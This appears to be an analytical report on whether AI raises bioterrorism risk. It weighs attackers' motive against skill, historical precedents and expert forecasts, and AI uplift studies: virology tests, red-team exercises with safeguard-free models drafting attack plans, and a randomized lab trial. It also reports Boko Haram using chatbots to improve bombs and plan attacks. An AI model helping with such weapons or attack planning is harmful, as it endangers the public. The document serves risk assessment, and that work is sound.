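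| Motive among skilled people, compared with others | Have both today | Have both once everyone is skilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as common | 0.1 | about 1,000 | 10,000-fold |
| Equally common | 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000-fold |
| Ten times as common | 10 | about 1,000 | 100-fold |

If Amodei is right about the correlation, the world is safer today and AI would make a bigger difference. But the number of dangerous people after AI has taught everyone is almost the same in each row of the table, because it depends on how many unskilled people have the motive. Even if experts are more dangerous than average, AI could still greatly increase the total. No real AI system would teach everyone perfectly, so we should expect far smaller increases in practice than the table shows.

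### What is known about violent people's education

Studies disagree about how educated terrorists are. *A public health approach to understanding and preventing violent radicalization* reports that violent radicals are, if anything, better educated than the general population. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, finds mixed evidence on both education and social class. The choice of comparison group may explain some of the disagreement. According to *The Base Rate Study*, one researcher found that 54 jihadist terrorists in Britain were more educated than the British public, while another study found that terrorists were generally less educated than people who held extreme views but weren't violent.

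*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* makes the second kind of comparison, with about 100 people in each group. Before they radicalized, 14.0% of those who later took part in terrorist violence had completed higher education, compared with 15.5% of those who didn't, so having a degree made no visible difference. While they were radicalizing, 72% of the violent group had a job or were in education, compared with 86% of the others. This gives some support to Amodei's idea that people with a career to lose hold back, though people preparing for violence may also quit their jobs because of it.

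None of this research measures skill in biology, and most terrorists in these studies wanted to shoot or bomb people. Serial killers have presumably wanted to kill more consistently than most people, but they are also only a rough guide. An American database puts their average IQ at 94.5, slightly below the national average of 98, though this may not hold for those the police never caught.

### Engineers, pilots and biologists

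The best-known evidence that technical training and violent extremism can go together is *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog. They studied violent Islamists from the Muslim world and found that about 45% of those whose university subject was known had studied engineering, far above engineering's share of students in those countries. They found little sign that the pattern was due to militant groups recruiting engineers to build bombs. They attribute it partly to ambitious graduates who couldn't find the careers they expected, and partly to a liking for order and clear answers that they think is common among both engineers and radicals.

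This counts against the view that skilled people are contented professionals. A person can be disciplined and highly trained and still have a grievance, especially where good jobs are scarce. But Gambetta and Hertog found far fewer natural scientists than engineers among the militants, and an engineering degree is little help in using disease as a weapon. Most of the people they studied also belonged to movements with supporters and political aims, which gave them reasons to avoid causing an epidemic. Their work shows that technical education doesn't prevent political violence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether biologists want to cause mass death.

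Airline pilots are a more direct test, because nearly all of them could kill a planeload of people on any working day. They are trained, medically screened and reasonably well paid. Righetti counts six murder-suicides by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024, a rate he calculates as one per 3 million pilots per year. That is about 20 times the rate of public mass shootings among American adults, most of whom could get a gun.

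Six cases is a small sample, and a suicidal pilot may care little whether the passengers die. The act also takes minutes and needs no preparation, unlike a year of laboratory work. Still, the comparison doesn't fit the idea that skilled professionals are much less likely than other people to commit mass murder. It also suggests that ease and opportunity matter, since few of these pilots would have killed a hundred strangers if they had worked in an office.

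Among biologists, Ivins is the obvious example if the FBI had the right man, but he doesn't seem to have wanted mass death.

Righetti assigns biology PhDs a rate ten times that of science graduates and 30 times that of everyone else. Besides citing Ivins, he argues that biologists are more aware that this kind of attack is possible and have a better chance of success. Someone who expects a project to take a year and has a 1% chance of finishing it is less likely to begin than someone who expects to need three months and has a 20% chance.

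The second reason means that Righetti's rates and Amodei's claim don't directly conflict. Amodei is writing about who wants to kill millions of people, and Righetti is estimating who would start working towards it. Biologists could be less likely than average to want this and still be more likely to start, because non-experts know they would fail. If so, the low rate among non-experts partly reflects their lack of skill, and it could rise once they had help.

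Despite the higher rate for experts, biology PhDs are less than 2% of the people who start, on the figures in the first table, because there are so few of them. Righetti estimates that about 20% of these PhDs could do the laboratory work, compared with 1% of science graduates and 0.1% of others. If the same percentages apply to those who start, fewer than one in 100 would have the necessary laboratory skill, and about half of those who did would be biology PhDs. This helps explain why most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worry more about sophisticated attackers, who could succeed now, than about novices, while Amodei worries about the loner, who is among the 99% without the skill.

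The number of people in that 99% is the weakest figure. At the rates in the table, between two and three non-experts start each year. At the appendix's rate of one in a billion, about one would start every five years, so AI would have very few people to help.

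## Did earlier falls in skill barriers lead to more attacks?

Some kinds of violence became easier long before chatbots could help attackers, so we can look at how would-be attackers responded. Free bomb-making advice appeared on the web, followed later by cheap drones and guns that people can print at home. Many more people also learned laboratory biology. These changes are imperfect evidence of what AI will do, because policing and extremist movements were changing at the same time.

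### Bomb-making advice online

Bomb manuals circulated in print for decades before the web, and the American bombing wave of 1971 and 1972 happened without the internet. The web made it easier for someone working alone to find instructions and ask strangers about them. In 2014 the British intelligence chief Robert Hannigan said that Silicon Valley had built "the command-and-control networks of choice for terrorists". A Spanish security official warned that the Islamic State might be using the internet to organise an Ebola attack on the West. Reason (2014) reported both warnings but said there was good reason to doubt them.

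Its main evidence was *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism*, an article by David Benson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Benson compared the worldwide growth of internet access with the number of completed transnational attacks and found that attacks had not risen to match. He argues that state security agencies gain at least as much from the internet as terrorists do. Someone who searches for instructions or asks for help online leaves a trail, and the person who offers to help may be an undercover police officer.

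Benson counts completed transnational attacks, a measure that suits al-Qaeda better than it suits the people who would gain most from free instructions. It may miss a man who builds a bomb alone in his own country, and it excludes plots that police stop. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had learned how from an al-Qaeda magazine they found online. Benson was also writing before the worst years of jihadist violence in Western Europe. Western governments spent heavily on counter-terrorism after 2001, which could have hidden an improvement in attackers' abilities.

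*Communications Technology and Terrorism* found that, across 199 countries between 1970 and 2014, terrorism was most common where communications technology, including newspapers, radio and television, was at a middling level. Its explanation is that better communications first help terrorists to recruit and coordinate, and then help the authorities even more to monitor and arrest them. A straight line fitted to such a rise and fall is nearly flat, so an overall trend like Benson's could hide a real effect in some countries. But the study measures communication in general and can't isolate the effect of instructions.

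*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) looked at individuals instead, using records of 223 convicted terrorists based in Britain. Those who had committed bomb attacks were more likely than the rest to have learned online, and those who had attacked people without weapons were less likely to. People looked things up when their plans required it, so the finding doesn't show that online advice turned anyone into a bomber.

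### Vehicle attacks after Nice

Driving into a crowd requires no instructions. In 1973 Olga Hepnarová drove a truck into people waiting for a tram in Prague, killing eight. For decades afterwards the method remained rare outside Israel and the Palestinian territories. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen recommended it to Western followers in 2010, and the Islamic State's spokesman did the same in 2014, but only a handful of mostly small attacks followed. Then, on 14 July 2016, a man drove a truck through the Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people.

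Over the next 16 months, drivers attacked crowds in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. The method also spread beyond jihadists. A man who hated Muslims drove into worshippers near a London mosque in June 2017. A man who killed pedestrians in Toronto in 2018 told police he was avenging men whom women had rejected, though the judge concluded that he mainly wanted notoriety.

Trucks were no easier to drive in 2017 than in 2007, but by then the Nice attack had shown how many people one driver could kill. The Islamic State was also urging followers to attack at home, partly because it had become harder for them to reach Syria, and some of them would probably have used knives or bombs if Nice had never happened. The Barcelona cell had been preparing bombs until an accidental explosion wrecked its house, and its members turned to vehicles the next day. So Nice probably changed which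 weapons attackers chose, but it is harder to say whether it led more people to attack.

This fits Amodei's comparison of murder methods to fads. A few quiet years after AI reduces the skill a weapon requires would therefore be little reassurance, since anyone with a vehicle could have driven it into a crowd, yet the method went largely unused for four decades and then spread within months. Vehicle attacks do spread by imitation more easily than attacks with disease, because the result is immediate and people film it. The attacks in the cities above each killed far fewer people than the one in Nice, and many cities have since put up barriers.

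### Home-made guns and small drones

In 2013 an American group published plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department demanded their removal. More capable designs followed. In 2019 a German extremist attacked a synagogue in Halle with guns he had made himself, partly to show others that it could be done. The guns jammed repeatedly, he couldn't get through the synagogue door, and he killed two people nearby. He had modelled his attack on one seven months earlier in Christchurch, New Zealand, where a gunman with factory-made weapons killed 51 people at two mosques.

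Home-made guns seem to matter most where ordinary guns are hard to get. Japan has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, and the man who killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a gun he had built. Without that ability, he might have had to find another method. In the United States, police recovered about 1,600 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Many came from kits, and most turned up in ordinary criminal cases. Police were also getting better at reporting them, and murder rose sharply in 2020 for other reasons. American mass shooters have mostly used factory-made guns, which are easy to buy and more reliable.

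Shops don't sell biological weapons, so an attacker who wants one is in this respect more like Abe's killer than like an American mass shooter. But Abe's killer wanted to shoot one man at close range, and a crude weapon was enough for that.

Small drones had been on sale for several years before the Islamic State began using them in large numbers, dropping explosives on Iraqi troops during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Other insurgents and Mexican drug cartels also took them up. In 2018 attackers flew drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at a parade in Caracas, but killed nobody. Armed drones have spread fastest in wars, where groups already have explosives, workshops and plenty of chances to practise. In Western cities anyone can buy a drone, but a terrorist would still need those other things, and drones have been a minor weapon there compared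 with cars and knives.

### More biologists

Many more people are trained in biology than 25 years ago, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the field each year, and much laboratory work has become cheaper. If a shortage of trained people were all that prevented biological attacks, we would expect the attacks to have become more common. But the CBRN events in START's database have tended to become rarer since about 2000.

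The growth in biology training is the precedent closest to biological terrorism in subject, but it is a poor guide to AI. A doctorate takes years, usually among colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, so few people who want to commit mass murder soon would choose that route. A chatbot doesn't require admission to a programme and can help someone who already has a plan. The United States also tightened its controls on dangerous agents after the anthrax letters, so some of the new biologists faced obstacles that earlier ones had not. The growth in training is good evidence that it is safe to teach biology to people who want to be biologists, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to teach it to everyone else.

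### Where the hijackers went

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973 to make hijacking harder. A 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after screening began, so the detectors appeared to have worked.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They counted transnational attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts each series from the recent past of all the series, so it can detect whether kidnappings tend to rise after hijackings fall. They also used intervention analysis, which in its simplest form adds a variable that is zero before a policy begins and one afterwards. The variable's estimated effect shows how far each type of attack shifted from what its usual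 ups and downs would predict. They tested six policies this way.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages held inside a building all increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes attackers as having substituted other complicated operations for hijackings one for one. Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together.

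*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that defensive measures either make an attack harder or lower its chance of success. An attacker who still wants to act then picks the next best option, which can be worse for the public. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when attackers bypassed protected buildings and targeted people instead, there may have been fewer incidents, but casualties were higher.

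The United States and Cuba signed an agreement to punish or return hijackers in February 1973, weeks after passenger screening began, and the study's quarterly figures can't easily separate the effects of the two measures. A systematic review published by Public Safety Canada concludes that metal detectors reduce hijackings but suggests only that attackers may have switched to other methods. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

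If the one-for-one figure is right, motive roughly determined how many attacks there were, and difficulty determined what kind. A weapon that becomes easier should then draw people away from other weapons. But the hijackers mostly moved to similar operations, in which they still took hostages and used skills they already had. Spending a year developing a disease in a laboratory has little in common with carrying out a shooting. The people most likely to switch to disease may therefore be those already planning something slow and technical, such as a large bomb, and they are far fewer than gunmen.

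Availability alone has been a poor predictor of which methods attackers adopt. They often took up an available method only after an example, such as the Nice truck attack, or in a setting that suited the weapon, as with drones in Iraq. But trucks, guns and drones harm only the people within reach, so a slight increase in their use adds relatively few deaths and may not be noticeable in the statistics. An equally slight increase in the use of a contagious disease could kill more people than all the vehicle attacks in history, and none of these precedents made a weapon that spreads by itself easier to obtain.

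### The record of prediction

Since 2001, many specialists have predicted attacks that didn't happen. Tara O'Toole, who headed the University of Pittsburgh's biosecurity centre, called bioterrorism "one of the most pressing problems that we have on the planet today". The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg replied, "No. Absolutely not." According to a review from the Carnegie Endowment (2006), he objected that a well-known exercise had terrorists achieving something that neither the American nor the Soviet weapons programme had managed. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 unless the world acted urgently. No attack on the scale it feared took place, though the commissioners could argue that governments had acted.

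The forecasts in Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, are easier to score because they are numbers. Senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and received 85 replies. The respondents gave these chances of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years:

| Attack | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 29.2% | 20% |
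| Major biological attack by terrorists | 32.6% | 20% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

None of the four happened in those ten years. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found that none had happened since, and judged the experts poor predictors.

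That verdict is fair, but one decade without an attack is weaker evidence than it looks. If the four risks were independent, the experts' average answers would imply a 20% chance of a decade without any of these attacks, and their median answers a 33% chance. At the same rates, the chance of two such decades in a row would be 4% or 11%. Lugar pointed out that the risks are not independent, which probably makes a period without attacks somewhat more likely than these figures suggest. Even so, the experts were probably too pessimistic. They also forecast a median of four new nuclear powers within ten years, but only North Korea tested a bomb for the first time in that period.

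The survey had other weaknesses. Booker and colleagues found an unusual number of answers between 50% and 59%, which suggests that many people simply wrote 50%. An answer of 50% can mean "I have no idea" as easily as "one chance in two". Lugar chose experts whose opinions he valued and said the survey was not a scientific poll. Despite this warning, Booker and colleagues judged that 105 of the 119 documents they found citing the survey did so uncritically.

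Gregory Koblentz, a scholar of biological weapons, argues that both alarm and dismissal come partly from mental shortcuts. He sorts writers on CBRN terrorism into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists, who reach very different conclusions from the same few cases. Vivid stories can make an attack seem more likely than it is. President Clinton's concern about biological weapons in 1998 came partly from a thriller, Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*. Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more likely, even though each detail makes it less likely, because one more thing has to come true. The scenario-writing that Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues recommend carries this risk.

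People who dismiss the threat tend to rely too much on precedent. Before September 2001, an analyst could reasonably have said that hijackers take hostages to bargain, because nearly all of them had done so. The same reasoning would rule out an attack meant to start an epidemic until someone carried one out.

It is also hard to know which forecasters to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from a 2022 contest on risks including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. The questions were not specifically about terrorism, so the results are weak evidence of how well either group judges attackers.

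### A bet on a million casualties

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against this in 2017, with the winnings going to charity. Both explained their reasoning in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021). Rees thought that rare, extreme events dominate the risk, so long trends of improvement can give false comfort. Pinker replied that people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which distorts estimates of the odds, and that doomsday predictions had all proved false.

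Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties before the deadline. A natural pandemic did not count, but an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan would have, so in January 2021 Rees and Pinker agreed to wait for better evidence of the virus's origin. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Weeks before the new deadline, the science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, reported that none of the 11 had said so or seemed likely to. He expected Pinker to win the money but thought Rees deserved to.

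Both men distinguished the outcome of the bet from the scientific question of COVID's origin. Pinker (2024) wrote in *Betting men* that winning would not resolve that question. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak. Members of a World Health Organization advisory group write in *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

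The origin of Covid-19 hardly matters to the question of motive, because a lab leak would have been an accident. No terrorist had caused a million casualties with a disease by 2020, or come close. Rees had expected thousands or even millions of people to be capable of causing a biological catastrophe by then. If he was right about that, the absence of such an attack is strong evidence that the motive is rare, but it is weaker evidence if far fewer people were capable, as some of the experts Olvera interviewed believe.

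Pinker's argument depended on skill as well as motive. He wrote that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline" to make a superbug. Even if the number of people who want destruction stays the same, AI could give more of them the knowledge and skill.

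## How much relevant skill has AI been shown to add?

Without waiting for an attack, researchers can measure whether AI gives people more knowledge and skill. They can compare a model's answers to written questions with those of experts, run red-team exercises in which people play the attacker and specialists judge the plans, or give beginners real laboratory work and see whether those with AI do better. So far AI has made a large difference on written tasks but little or no difference in the laboratory.

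### Written tests

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in spring 2025. Its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, a kind of problem scientists usually solve from experience. The virologists used for comparison answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them, which shocked the test's designers.

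*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%. Both scores look low because each question comes with several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies all the true ones. Someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of six-statement questions right, and someone who did so 87% of the time would get about 44%. The model's lead is real, but the doubled score may reflect a much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements.

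Other models have since outscored the experts. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that its Claude models rose from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. Later scores are not always comparable, because some developers use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. It also cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

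A high score for a model doesn't show how much a person would gain from using it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured that gain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. On written and computer tasks, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

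That comparison slightly favors the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had ample time, and only ten of the 57 novices took the written tests. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best out of the models, so a model's score when working alone may overstate what its user can do.

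AI companies used to find low scores on written tests reassuring, since a model that knew less than an expert could hardly replace one. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so companies can't use them to rule out a risk. High scores are also weak evidence that a risk exists, because answering questions about an experiment is very different from doing it.

### Plans on paper

Red-team exercises are a little closer to an attack, because people have to use the model to produce a plan. Early ones found little effect. Chan and colleagues describe a RAND exercise that found no statistically significant improvement in the viability of plans made with AI over those made without it. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns, which was a fair reading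 at the time.

The results changed in 2025, when Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, gives the improvement as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic attributes the contrast with the RAND exercise to better models, though the missing safeguards may also have contributed.

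In a newer exercise, participants using Claude Mythos 5.2 got a lot of work done quickly, but graders doubted that most of it would succeed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's safety report in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has ever scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

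Nobody can check such a grade by carrying out the plan, so the results depend on what the graders think makes attacks fail. If they underestimate the laboratory work, a good plan will look more dangerous than it is. Paper exercises also don't test whether someone could get the materials or persist for months, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest of its kind (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also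 use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and worked alone on five tasks that model parts of a virology project. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of people in each group who completed the three core tasks.

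Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* avoids using "uplift" as its main label for such effects because the word implies an improvement, which some studies, including this one, don't find.

The result surprised nearly everyone. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report asking 77 forecasters to predict it. The table compares the median forecasts with the rates the trial's researchers assumed when they planned it and with the outcome.

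| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, though this ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

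AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. In one core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

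Participants who had AI became less impressed with it as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model. Heavier users of AI were not noticeably more successful in the one task where the researchers could test this.

### What the trial could not detect

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing instead of 6.6%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. The result is good evidence against the 27% that the median forecaster expected, but weak evidence against a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

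In some ways the participants had an easier task than an attacker would. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately rather than as one complete project. They also paid participants by the hour, with a bonus at the end, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. The trial therefore measured the skill of people who had been given a reason to keep attending. A person working in secret would have to persist without pay or encouragement.

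In other ways, participants had it harder than a real attacker would. Their sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, which is the threshold for a serious start in Righetti's risk model. A determined attacker could keep going much longer. Participants couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never sent a model a picture of their work. Someone who had spent a year learning to use these systems might get more out of them.

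The participants also differed from the people at the centre of the argument about motive. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biological subjects, so they were probably more capable than Amodei's disturbed loner, but they were far less capable than the trained scientists whom many biosecurity experts worry about more. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, says in a piece for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial directly covers only one danger, a novice doing laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

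Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and by November 2026 Anthropic had reached Claude Mythos 5.2, several generations beyond the Claude Opus 4 that participants used at the start. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made one standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. This is evidence about the quality of the model's ideas, but it doesn't show that a beginner could carry them out. Still, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst frontier models could do.

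After learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed in a repeat of the study with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These are small increases for such a fast-moving technology, and the forecasters may have overcorrected because their earlier forecasts were too high. But a fivefold advantage for the AI group would roughly double their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak caused by people.

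Repeating the trial would be much more useful than another forecast. The first trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading written test, but took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what results from quicker tests mean. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial this long will nearly always test older models.

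### How much of the skill is tacit?

The gap between results on written tests and results in the laboratory has intensified an older dispute about tacit knowledge. If most of the difficulty lies in practised skill, a model that can supply everything in the literature may add little.

Ouagrham-Gormley is the best-known defender of that view. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that teams build the necessary skill by working together for years, and that money and documents are poor substitutes for it. The practitioners Olvera interviewed, some with decades of laboratory experience, also see a wide gap between a written procedure and the work itself, but they disagree about its size. The two experts who gave such different estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes disagreed partly about how difficult one stage of the laboratory work is.

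Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published in December 2025. They argue that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security", because much of what makes technical projects succeed can be put into words and models can supply it. After long conversations with three models from 2024, they concluded that such systems could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

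Brent and McKelvey's conclusion goes further than their evidence. They judged whether the models' guidance was accurate, not whether a beginner could follow it. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case shows what a determined person can do alone, but Danzig's team found after studying Aum that chemistry is easier than biology to learn from a recipe.

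Jasper Götting of SecureBio gave Transformer a more persuasive reason to think AI might be able to supply tacit knowledge. He suggested that people call some knowledge tacit because they can't remember so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them. A model can store those facts, so part of what looks like a feel for the work may be information. That would explain why o3 did so well on a test designed to measure hands-on knowledge, though having the information wouldn't replace manual dexterity.

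The laboratory results partly support each side. Hardly anyone in the 2025 trial completed the core tasks, which fits the practitioners' experience. But more than half of the participants without AI succeeded at the task that experts had thought would depend heavily on a practised eye and hand. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, all eight participants also did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without AI. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks in the 2025 trial, so some of the failures came from bad information, which better models can correct.

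Hands-on skill may therefore be less of an obstacle than the practitioners think, at least for separate tasks in a well-equipped laboratory. But Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is about whole programmes, in which people must combine many steps and keep a team working. Eight weeks of separate exercises can't test that. Olvera also accepts that robots could reduce the competence an attacker needs, and Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which AI systems directed laboratory robots through simple procedures.

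### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to act before researchers settle these questions, and many set capability thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

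In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model, had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have counted as crossing it, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

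The margin seems narrow. Anthropic wrote that its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. In December 2025, OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer.

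A company may treat a model as able to help a beginner make a weapon even though the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit. This is partly because the newer models are much stronger than the ones in the trial. Companies also act on risks they can't rule out. Anthropic called it a precautionary step when it first applied its stronger safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A company's judgment that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore weaker evidence of added skill than a successful trial would be.

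These thresholds measure capability and assume the motive. CB-1 refers to "someone with a basic technical background" who is trying to make a weapon, but does not estimate how many such people exist. Opus 5.5 would have reached CB-1 even if nobody wanted to make a weapon. The two thresholds also concern very different numbers of people, since tens of millions have a basic technical background but few groups have the resources to develop a new weapon.

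Companies leave motive out partly because they can test a model repeatedly but can't run a trial to find out who would misuse it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic admitted it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacks access to restricted information. It was also unsure how a model's capabilities translate into real-world risk. Anthropic says governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that AI companies don't.

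## What have violent actors done with AI so far?

AI companies know little about who wants to misuse their models, but former members of armed groups can describe how those groups used AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in north-east Nigeria. Her study, published in July 2026, is the most detailed account so far of a violent group using AI. The former members described using it to help them fight with guns, bombs and drones, whereas most researchers had thought that jihadists were adopting AI slowly and mainly for propaganda.

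### Boko Haram

Boko Haram's two main factions, which are rivals, have both used chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One of the factions belongs to the Islamic State. Members asked for help identifying and repairing captured weapons, improving bombs, planning attacks and working out afterwards what had gone wrong. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that fighters also got advice on crossing defensive trenches by motorcycle, and that some said AI had helped them improve armed drones.

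The Islamic State did much to organise this. From about 2023 its operatives trained selected commanders and supplied both laptops and paid subscriptions. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The factions then set up teams of five to 20 people, who put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

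The interviewees credited AI with more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. The group could have learned this from an army manual, but apparently had not.

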